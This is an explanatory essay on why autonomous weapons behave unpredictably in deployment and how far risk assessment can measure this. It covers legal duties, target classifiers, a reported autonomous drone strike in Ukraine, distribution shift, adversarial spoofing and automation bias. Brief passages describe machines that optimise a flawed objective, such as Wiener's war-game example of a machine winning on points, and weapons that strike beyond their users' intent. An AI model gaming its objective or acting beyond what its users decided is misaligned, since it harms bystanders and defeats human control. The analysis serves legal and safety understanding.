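# Unpredictable behaviour of autonomous weapons in deployment, and what risk assessment can measure

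## What an autonomous weapon is and who must foresee its behaviour

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People design, approve and launch it, but after launch nobody picks the particular object it hits. Whoever is responsible for the weapon must therefore work out beforehand what it will do, often in a place they have not seen and at a time they cannot set. Sea mines posed a simpler form of this problem more than a century ago. Developers now give drones software that recognises targets in camera images, and its behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings is much harder to foresee than that of a tripwire.

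One response is to treat the uncertainty as a risk and assess it, as engineers and climate scientists do with other dangers. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), argue that a structured assessment helps to evaluate, and even quantify, how unpredictable these weapons are in deployment. Whether it can depends on what the weapon's users do not know, which in turn depends on how the weapon comes to strike.

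### How the weapon comes to strike

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar reflections. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. This does not require advanced technology. The ICRC's definition includes landmines and, at least in their automatic modes, the rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Air-defence systems generally run on simple fixed rules rather than AI, according to the ICRC's questions and answers on the subject.

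With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a pilot watches a video feed, chooses a particular vehicle or person, and attacks. Some drones can "lock on" to a vehicle that the pilot marks on the screen. The software then follows that vehicle through the last stretch of the flight, even if jamming has cut the radio link. A person chose the target and knows what it is, although the drone can look autonomous because nobody is steering it at the moment of impact. The ICRC leaves such weapons outside its definition. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls the capacity to select a target without a human the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. This capacity also distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools, which only inform a choice that a human makes.

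Suppose, though, that an officer sends a drone to attack any truck inside a certain square on the map. The officer has chosen only a category of target, and the software selects which truck to attack. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, has considered this case. The draft definition in its *Rolling Text* (2025) allows a system to count as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The group's chair explained, in a session that the UN transcribed, that this includes setting a class of targets within which the system itself determines what to engage, so the officer's drone can count as autonomous. The wording is not final. The group has argued for two years over whether "identify" belongs beside "select" and "engage", and a conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate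 a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The American, Red Cross and UN definitions that Sari (2026) compares have much the same core. Blanchard and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. A landmine easily meets the Red Cross definition but barely meets theirs. The difference matters for forecasting because a weapon's behaviour is harder to foresee if it adapts than if it always reacts in the same way.

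### What the user does not know

The user of an autonomous weapon can choose its target profile and the area and hours in which it is active, but what it strikes depends on what is there at the time. The weapon may strike three times if three vehicles that match the profile drive into the area, or not at all if none do, and it may strike a farmer's truck that happens to have the right outline. The ICRC (2026) wrote in an August advocacy paper that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". This is true even of a weapon that works exactly as its designers intended, just as an engineer who knows everything about a mine's fuse still can't know who will step on it.

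How much this matters depends on the target profile and where the weapon is used. According to the ICRC, a weapon that reacts to an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and course is less likely to hit a merchant ship, whereas one meant for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Most autonomous weapons in service are closer to the submarine case. Armed forces aim them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening these limits on targets and locations.

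### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, of a test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut with a "Terminator mode" switched on. The drones cut their communications link, searched the area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. No person approved the strikes. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

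The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about the New Scientist article, dates the test to two years before publication. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

Kokhanovskyy was confident about the area as a whole, but not about what was in it. To find that out, operators sent piloted drones afterwards, and they concluded from the footage that the ten machines had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, counts at least two dead combatants and thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. The only source for this account is one drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and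 officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The account would also be hard to check because, as Small Wars Journal points out, drones that fly without a data link may leave no video or operator logs.

### How the software recognises a target

In the simplest weapons, the target profile is a single threshold, such as a certain weight on a pressure plate. In a drone that finds its targets by camera, the profile can be an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier learns from many images that people have labelled "truck", "tank", "bus" and so on, without anyone specifying what a truck looks like. It contains a large set of adjustable numbers, often millions, which start out random. During training, a procedure feeds in an image, compares the program's answer with the human label, and changes each number slightly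 in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then moves on to the next image. After enough rounds, the program gives the right label for most of the training images and, if training has gone well, for new images that resemble them.

DefenseScoop reported that Enabled Intelligence, a start-up in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of labelled combat-drone footage from Ukraine to its library (cited in Сизов, 2026, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*). Developers can use the footage to train target recognition.

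The classifier produces a raw number for each category when given a new image. A last step usually turns these numbers into scores that add up to one. The standard method, softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the raw numbers are 2.0 for truck, 1.0 for bus and 0.1 for tank, the powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and the scores are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

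The 0.66 is a 66 per cent chance that the object is a truck only if somebody has checked, under similar conditions, that about 66 in 100 objects with this score are trucks. Otherwise it means only that "truck" fits the image best of the available categories. The scores add up to one whatever the camera picks up. If it picks up a combine harvester, for which this classifier has no category, the classifier still divides the total among truck, bus and tank, and one of the three scores may well be high. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the related point that developers train a model on what a category of target looks like but never show it the actual object that the weapon will attack. The operators of the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had likewise chosen only a category of target.

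Before the launch, somebody must also decide how high a score has to be for the weapon to attack, without knowing which objects it will encounter. At a threshold of 0.9 the weapon will pass over many real targets, and lowering the threshold to 0.6 will make it attack more things that are not targets. As long as some trucks and some harvesters get the same score, no threshold can prevent both errors.

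### Who needs a forecast

A mistaken strike can also be an unlawful one. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack:

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they can expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
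- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

Each duty involves a judgement about particular circumstances, which can change. A civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they use it. A soldier who is a lawful target becomes a protected person by surrendering, which can take seconds. Someone who picks a target and fires at once can check these circumstances first. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge them when activating it, for a strike that may come hours later.

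Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with such a weapon begins when someone activates it or when an object triggers the strike. The ICRC argues for activation, because humans must make the legal assessments and there is no further human step at which to make them after that. It also cites the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the time soldiers lay the mine. If the ICRC is right, the commander who activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, and must allow for any reasonably foreseeable change. States disagree about how much uncertainty the law permits here.

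No commander can produce such a forecast alone. Much earlier, the designer has to ask whether the things that fit the target profile will be military objectives, and whether the sensors can detect the features the profile relies on. The tester needs to find out how often the finished weapon does what its designers intended, and under which conditions it stops doing so. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, so the legal reviewer must anticipate how the weapon will behave in its normal or expected use. If machine learning later changes how the weapon selects targets, the state has to review it again. The commander has the narrower and harder task of foreseeing what the weapon will do at a particular place and time, with particular people nearby.

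An assessment that satisfies one of the people who must foresee a weapon's behaviour can be of little use to another. A tester may find that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in fifty on a test range, but the commander will still not know what it would do on a road full of refugees. This is a reason to repeat the assessment at every stage, and states have accepted this in principle. Under a 2019 guiding principle of the UN expert group, quoted by Blanchard and colleagues, risk assessments should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides scenarios on land, at sea and in the air for use in operational planning, setting technical requirements, training legal advisers and national weapons reviews.

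### Likelihood and severity

Blanchard and colleagues use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of killing one bystander and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing ten both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Many people would still find the second worse, which is a reason to consider likelihood and severity separately.

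Risk in this sense differs from unpredictability. Blanchard and colleagues allow that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. A predictable weapon can also carry high risk. Kokhanovskyy says his forecast that everything in the area would be dead was a good one, but the dead would have included any civilian who had wandered into that field.

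## What it means for a weapon's behaviour to be predictable

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi et al., 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. The answer has to be available when somebody deploys the system. An engineer who reads a drone's logs a week later may be able to explain every strike, but that explanation comes too late for the officer who had to launch it. The paper calls the lack of such foresight the predictability problem.

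A strike can be unforeseen without being a mistake, so fixing errors in a weapon removes only part of its unpredictability. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack military trucks in one square kilometre, expecting it to find a convoy on the main road. Instead, it finds and hits a lone ammunition truck behind a clinic, and the explosion wrecks the clinic. The drone classified the truck correctly and followed its instructions, but the officer did not foresee the strike. Taddeo and colleagues argue that even if designers and developers made no errors, a deployed system could still produce "formally correct (but unwanted)" outcomes of this sort.

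The meaning of "predictable" is still unclear. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release for a study of the subject by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Much of the confusion arises because people use the word for forecasts of different things.

### Mechanism and outcome

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes two senses of predictability. A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if people know how it carries out its task, and in the broad sense if they know what will result from activating it in particular circumstances.

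An anti-personnel landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, because its fuse works the same way every time but nobody can say who will step on it. The same is true of a loitering weapon that circles until it detects a certain type of radar signal and then dives at the source.

How predictable a mine's behaviour is depends on how one describes that behaviour. We can be confident that the mine will explode under the next heavy thing to tread on it, but can only guess that it will kill a soldier. Someone who lays it on the path to a village well can predict fairly reliably that it will kill or injure a villager, because they know who uses the path, not because they know how the fuse works.

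The outcome of using any autonomous weapon is uncertain. According to the ICRC, AI, and machine learning in particular, can also make the process that leads to it unpredictable. A system that behaves predictably in one environment may stop doing so in another, so its design alone does not determine how predictable it is.

### One strike, many strikes and the people nearby

A forecast can also cover many attacks or only one. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong vehicle in one attack out of fifty. If its errors are independent and conditions stay the same, a thousand attacks will include about 20 errors, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the number will fall between roughly 11 and 29. That forecast is useful to a ministry deciding whether to buy the weapon, but a commander about to launch it once learns only that there is a 2 per cent chance it will pick the wrong vehicle.

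Neither figure is a good measure of the harm. The 20 wrong vehicles might be empty trucks, or one of them might be a bus carrying forty people. To forecast the effects on people, an assessor also needs to know who is on the road at that hour. The assumption that errors are independent is also optimistic. Copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistake about the same combine harvester, so errors may cluster.

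The outcome of a system's actions is sometimes easier to predict than the actions themselves. Someone watching a chess program play an amateur can't say which move the program will make next but can be nearly certain that it will win. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes a description of this as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". In chess, the rules define the outcome completely. A drone may just as predictably destroy a truck, but its commander is also responsible for everything else that happens during the attack.

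### Reliability, understanding, control and randomness

Reliability is how often a system does what it was designed to do under stated conditions. A drone whose camera fails in every fog is unreliable in a foggy region, but anyone with a weather forecast can predict the failures. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also distinguishes reliability from predictability because failures can be predictable. A landmine is the opposite case, since it is reliable but its effects are unpredictable.

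In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the UN talks on these weapons, Wallach (2016) suggested that nobody needed to define predictability until engineering standards of reliability stopped being enough for machines with some capacity to learn. His own definition still leans towards reliability, because it requires the anticipated behaviour to occur and to yield "the intended result". The drone in the fog would therefore count as unpredictable. But for a commander deciding whether to launch, a failure that everyone can foresee is a much smaller problem than one that nobody can.

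Understandability concerns why a system does what it does. Holland Michel (2020), in the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, treats it as a separate requirement from predictability, so AI should do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand. How predictable and how understandable a weapon needs to be may vary from one use to another. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, also lists understandability, predictability and reliability as different dimensions of transparency.

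Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks that soldiers mostly don't need to know why a weapon behaves as it does. A soldier who knows when a weapon will work and when it won't can use it responsibly without being able to explain its "actions", much as soldiers have long worked with animals. Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate why it has started to misbehave.

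This seems right for a weapon that soldiers have used many times in similar conditions. But a handler's feel for a dog comes from long experience with that dog, and it is least dependable when the dog meets something new. Knowing what the classifier responds to gives a user some basis for predicting the weapon's behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings, where a user who knows only its past record has to hope that the record still applies. This helps only if the explanation of what the classifier responds to is accurate. Marijan describes a common technique in which engineers train a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the outputs of a complex one. People can read the simple model, but it only approximates the complex one and may leave out the feature that matters in the new surroundings.

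Control is the ability to change what a system does or to stop it, and it is different from predictability. A gunner can predict roughly where a shell will land but cannot change its course after firing. If a drone needs approval before each attack, its supervisor can refuse an attack even though they may be unable to predict which vehicle the drone will select next. In practice, control often requires some prediction, because a supervisor has to judge when to step in. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could deactivate the systems.

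Randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for unpredictability. Nobody can reliably predict a single coin toss, but 10,000 tosses are very likely to produce about 5,000 heads. A neural network may contain no randomness and still behave in ways its developers did not expect.

### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point. The gunner has aleatoric uncertainty about where the next one will land, because small variations in powder, barrel and wind affect each shell differently. If nobody has measured the spread, the gunner also has epistemic uncertainty about whether that distance is 50 metres or 200.

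More test shots give a gunner a better estimate of how widely the shells scatter, but they don't reduce the scatter. Firing 400 shots instead of 100 roughly halves the error in the estimate. The gunner can then estimate reliably how likely a shell is to land within a given circle on the map, and see which houses are inside it. This is why armies can plan an attack with a weapon that scatters its shells.

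Some of what looks like chance is ignorance that measurement can reduce. A gunner who measures the wind before each shot can correct for part of what looked like random error. Much of the uncertainty about an autonomous weapon can, in principle, be reduced in the same way. For example, testers could find out whether the classifier confuses harvesters with trucks by showing it harvesters. But they would have to think of harvesters first, and as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) puts it, "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". Testing the classifier on a thousand more images of trucks would not reveal how it handles harvesters.

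### A formal measure

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns these ideas into a quantity. It starts from the observation that a phenomenon may look unpredictable until somebody finds the pattern, so any measure must state who is forecasting and with what resources. In slightly simplified notation, the unpredictability Q of a system is

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | H), v)]

Here V is the "validity" of the outcome, for instance 1 if the weapon hits a lawful target and 0 if it hits anything else. H is the history available to the forecaster, which includes the situations so far, the systems and users involved, and how earlier cases turned out. The forecaster uses H to produce p̂, a probability for each value of V. Once the actual result v is known, the scoring rule S gives a penalty that grows with the distance between forecast and result. E is the average penalty over all the situations in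 question. The minimum is taken over every forecaster possible within given limits on data, time and computing power, so Q is the average penalty of the best forecaster within those limits.

A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The paper applies it to a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best possible forecast is 0.7 on every toss. Its penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Extra data cannot lower this average, because it comes entirely from chance.

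Suppose two drones each hit the right target in 80 flights out of 100. Drone A fails only on the 20 flights that take place at dusk, while drone B's failures have no pattern that anyone can find. The best forecast for drone B is always a 0.8 chance of success, which gives an average penalty of 0.16. A forecaster who knows the time of day can predict every flight of drone A correctly, with a penalty of zero. Without that knowledge, the best average penalty for drone A is also 0.16. The two drones are equally reliable, but how predictable drone A is depends on what the forecaster knows. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with six self-driving cars that all succeed 62.5 per cent of the time. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on the fog, while two of the cars show no simple pattern.

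A drone that always hit the wrong target would also score zero for unpredictability, since a forecaster could foresee every failure. The paper's goal is therefore to find systems that combine low unpredictability with high validity. The paper also proposes mapping a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which a system works well enough and the forecasts of its success are good enough. For drone A, the envelope would be daylight. The forecast covers only whether the drone will succeed, not which truck it will hit. This makes forecasting far easier, but it helps a commander only if "success" covers everything the commander must answer for, including the clinic.

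So Blanchard and colleagues have some grounds for saying that people can quantify unpredictability. But the value of Q depends on the forecaster and the mix of situations. A designer with the full test records and a commander with a two-page manual will get different values for the same drone, and both values are averages over situations that may not resemble the ones the drone faces tomorrow.

### A network without chance, and what the theorems prove

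An ordinary image classifier produces the same scores every time it is given the same picture. In the terms of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a fully deterministic system has zero unpredictability for a forecaster with unlimited resources, although finding such a forecaster may be impossible in practice.

Anyone with a copy of the network can find its output for a given picture in a fraction of a second, but at launch the drone's camera has not yet taken the picture. Nor can anyone test every possible picture beforehand, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 forms. Testers can only try a sample and hope that the network treats the rest in a similar way, which is hard to check because they cannot work out its reasoning from its millions of numbers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the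 Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that an opaque program which only identifies objects leaves the next step to a human. Built into a weapon that engages what it identifies, the same program can lead to mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen.

Blanchard and colleagues mention that formal proofs of limits on prediction have existed since the 1950s, and cite the logician Henry Gordon Rice and the physicist Cristopher Moore. Both results are real, but readers can easily take them to prove more than they do.

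Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which shows that such a method could be used to solve the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that this problem, telling for every program and input whether the program will ever finish, has no general solution.

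No checker can determine, for every program, whether there is at least one picture to which the program responds "attack". Suppose one could, and we wanted to know whether a program X ever finishes on an input w. We could write a new program that, when given a picture, first runs X on w, ignores the result, and then passes the picture to an ordinary targeting program that responds "attack" to some pictures. If X finishes, the new program also responds "attack" to some pictures. If X runs for ever, the new program never reaches the targeting step, so it never responds "attack". We could therefore use the checker to determine whether X finishes on w, which no method can do for every X and w.

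The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. People may still be able to predict particular programs in particular cases, as *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes of the halting problem. Engineers can also build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". The classifier in a drone is very different from the troublesome programs in the proof, because it performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops. Running it on a given picture will therefore always show whether the drone would attack. The obstacle is practical, since there are too many possible pictures to test them all. Even for arbitrary machines, Fox (2024) finds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide that a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. This disputes an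 earlier paper by Alfonseca and others.

Moore showed in 1990 that a particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can imitate a general-purpose computer. Because of the halting problem, there may then be no general method for answering questions about its long-run motion, even for someone who knows its starting position exactly. This is a stronger form of unpredictability than chaos, in which forecasts fail because tiny errors in measuring the starting position grow over time. *Unpredictability of AI* extends the idea to any physical system that maps onto a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An office computer is such a system, apart from its limited memory, yet its users correctly predict that a spreadsheet will add up a column. Moore's result also concerns specially constructed motions over unlimited time, so it has little bearing on a drone with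 half an hour of battery.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the claim that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His evidence was IBM's checkers-playing program, which gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces and chose the move with the highest total. The program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit those that ended in victory. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, using tactics that Wiener said "may be quite unforeseen".

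Wiener conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished its task. He extended this concern to war. A machine that learned to decide when to launch missiles would have to practise on war games, because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

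Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, and that any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) was still critical of Wiener, calling his later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified".

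Samuel was right that every move followed from his rules and the record of games, but he could not have listed the moves in advance, or he would not have lost. Taddeo and colleagues in effect side with Wiener, because on their definition predictability depends only on whether somebody could have foreseen the outcome at deployment, not on whether it follows logically from the working of the system. Samuel's argument bears more on responsibility. If the machine has no will of its own, the people who wrote the rules and launched it can't shift the blame onto it.

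### Degrees and physical limits

Wallach holds that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that predictability comes in degrees, which can in theory be expressed as probabilities. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a spectrum, and doubt that either extreme occurs in practice. The spectrum runs from mechanical systems that hardly adapt, which are close to fully predictable, to systems so erratic that no armed force would deploy them, if only because they would be useless in battle. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons therefore requires someone to decide what degree of unpredictability to prohibit.

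Even when a weapon is very unpredictable, its hardware and software specifications limit what it can do, as Blanchard and colleagues observe. The hardware limits are firmer because they hold whatever the classifier does. A drone that flies at 90 kilometres an hour and has battery for 20 minutes can't strike anything more than 30 kilometres from its launch point, and with a single small warhead it can strike only once. A commander can work out the worst case from these figures without knowing anything about the software. That worst case can be very wide, since a circle with a radius of 30 kilometres covers about 2,800 square kilometres and may contain several towns. Ten such drones can make at most ten strikes, but the hardware limits don't determine where in that circle those strikes will land.

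## How uncertainty about behaviour arises in operation

An autonomous weapon's battery and warhead limit what it can strike. Within those limits, what it strikes depends on its software, its surroundings and the people who use it, any of which can differ from what the designer expected. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, nevertheless thinks that calling complex autonomous systems simply "unpredictable" is a misunderstanding. Such a system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but nobody can confidently check its behaviour under all of them, so its users are unsure which conditions will make it fail.

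### Unfamiliar surroundings

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Training adjusts an image classifier's parameters only to reduce its errors on the training images. If nearly all the military trucks in those images are dull green, the classifier may learn to identify military trucks by their colour. Training won't correct this, because relying on colour gives the right answer on the training images.

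Suppose a simplified network has two categories and adds up evidence for each. "Military truck" gets 1.5 for a boxy outline and another 1.5 for a green surface, while "civilian truck" always gets 2.0. A green army truck then has totals of 3.0 and 2.0, which softmax turns into scores of 0.73 and 0.27. A white delivery truck has totals of 1.5 and 2.0, which become 0.38 and 0.62, so the network correctly labels it civilian. In a farming district where the grain trucks have green tarpaulins, the same unchanged network gives every grain truck a score of 0.73 for "military truck" and mislabels it.

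To foresee this error, the designers would have to discover that the network relies on colour and also know about the tarpaulins.

A shift in the mix of objects a weapon encounters can do harm even if the network classifies each kind of object as accurately as it did in testing. For example, a classifier might recognise 90 per cent of military trucks and mistake 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a test range with 500 of each, it flags 450 military trucks and 5 civilian ones, so 99 per cent of the trucks it flags are military. On a road with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it flags about 9 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so just over half of the trucks it flags are civilian.

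Software that runs on fixed rules has the same weakness. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when the jets crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The engineers knew about the date line, but had not learned from their tests what the software would do there. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction.

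### Objectives that leave something out

Petrov considered whether an attack of that size made sense, which the warning system could not assess. In machine learning, developers express what they want as an objective, a formula that scores the program's answers during training. Training improves the score, and it improves other things only if they happen to correlate with it.

Developers might score a classifier by the share of pictures it labels correctly. For example, they might test two versions on 1,000 pictures, 10 of ambulances and 990 of military vehicles. Version A mislabels 20 military vehicles and no ambulances, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. Version B mislabels 5 military vehicles and mistakes 8 ambulances for military trucks, but it scores higher because it is right 98.7 per cent of the time. If the developers count each ambulance error as ten ordinary errors, A scores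 better, with 20 penalty points to B's 85. But they can add such a penalty only for things they have thought of, and a list that includes ambulances may still omit a tractor pulling a trailer full of evacuees.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) quotes a definition that attributes machine-learning accidents to a wrong "objective function", carelessness about the learning process, or mistakes in implementation.

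A weapon can also hit the kind of target it was designed for, but at the wrong time. Scharre imagines a fully autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis, before fighting starts. The drone detects and destroys an enemy radar that matches its target profile. Its instructions described the radar but did not cover whether the two countries were at war, so the strike may start a war that the people who deployed the drone had not decided to start.

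### Learning and updates after testing

A network uses many of the same numbers for every category, so retraining it to improve one answer can change others. Engineers who find that a drone misses snow-covered tanks may retrain its network with pictures of them added. If the old version got 95 out of 100 test objects right and the new one gets 97, the new version may have corrected two errors and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected five and introduced three. In the second case, the drone now fails on three objects that testers had seen it recognise. Testers will notice this only if they repeat the whole test and compare the two versions' answers one by one.

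Changes to ordinary code carry a similar risk. According to Scharre, the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at the lower rate, an update of 100,000 lines would contain 10 to 50 errors. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at that rate it would have at least 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same labour-intensive process unfeasible for much larger programs.

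If a weapon keeps learning in the field, its parameters also depend on what it has encountered there. After a week of patrolling different towns, two identical drones will differ, and neither will exactly match the drone that testers examined. This matters more for reusable weapons than for single-use drones, which have only one flight to learn from, although developers can use recordings from that flight to retrain the next batch. UNIDIR notes a widespread assumption that designers can always inspect and alter the code, but finds it unclear how well this safeguard works for systems that optimise themselves.

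### Deception by an enemy

An enemy, unlike bad weather, searches for a weapon's weak points. Scharre mentions that an enemy can hack into the software, send false data ("spoofing"), or exploit reactions that the enemy has learned to predict ("behavioural hacking").

An average error rate is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform against an enemy who is trying to fool it. A classifier that gets one picture in 10,000 wrong looks very dependable if the pictures turn up at random. But an enemy who finds out what sort of picture fools it can present that sort every time, and can choose the deception after the designer has finished the software.

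A network can make mistakes that no human would make, so designers can't find all the images it will misidentify by asking what people might confuse. Scharre cites a 2015 study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune of networks that could generally identify objects about as well as humans. When shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. These networks are more than a decade old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

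Deception also gives armed forces a reason to want some unpredictability. UNIDIR points out that a commander would not want friendly autonomous weapons to be so predictable that an adversary could easily counter them. Ideally, only the weapon's own side could forecast its behaviour, but an enemy who watches enough attacks or captures a drone may learn to do so too.

### Machines that react to each other

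Two machines can each work as designed and together do something that neither designer foresaw. Suppose two countries post armed robots along a border. One country's robots fire 1.2 shots for every shot they detect, and the other's fire 0.8. Each exchange multiplies the firing by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it dies down. If the second country raises its figure to 1, each exchange multiplies the firing by 1.2, and after ten exchanges it is about six times as heavy. Whether the firing grows or fades depends on the product of the two figures, which neither country knows because each keeps its figure secret.

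Something similar may have happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. As Scharre recounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that a program had completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and drove prices down. Other researchers dispute this explanation, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators have since introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 tripped on a single day in August 2015, but a war has no regulator who can halt both sides.

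In a swarm, machines on the same side also react to each other. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and testers would also have to consider larger groups. Scharre compares swarms to ants, termites and bees, whose collective behaviour arises from many simple individuals coordinating their actions.

Weapons that run the same software can also fail together without interacting. If each of 100 weapons has an independent 1 per cent chance of a wrong strike, the expected number of wrong strikes is one, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. Suppose instead that all 100 have the same flaw, triggered by a kind of weather that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring. The expected number is still one, but there is now a 1 per cent chance of 100 wrong strikes. Scharre thinks this is an important difference between machines and soldiers, because thousands of soldiers are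 extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake.

### Operators who trust the system too much

Many automated weapons have a supervisor who can approve or stop an attack. How much this helps depends on how often the supervisor notices an error. If a machine proposes a wrong target once in 100 cases and the supervisor catches nine out of ten of these errors, one case in 1,000 ends in a wrong strike. After months without a visible mistake, the supervisor may catch only one in ten, and the rate rises to nine in 1,000 even though the machine hasn't changed.

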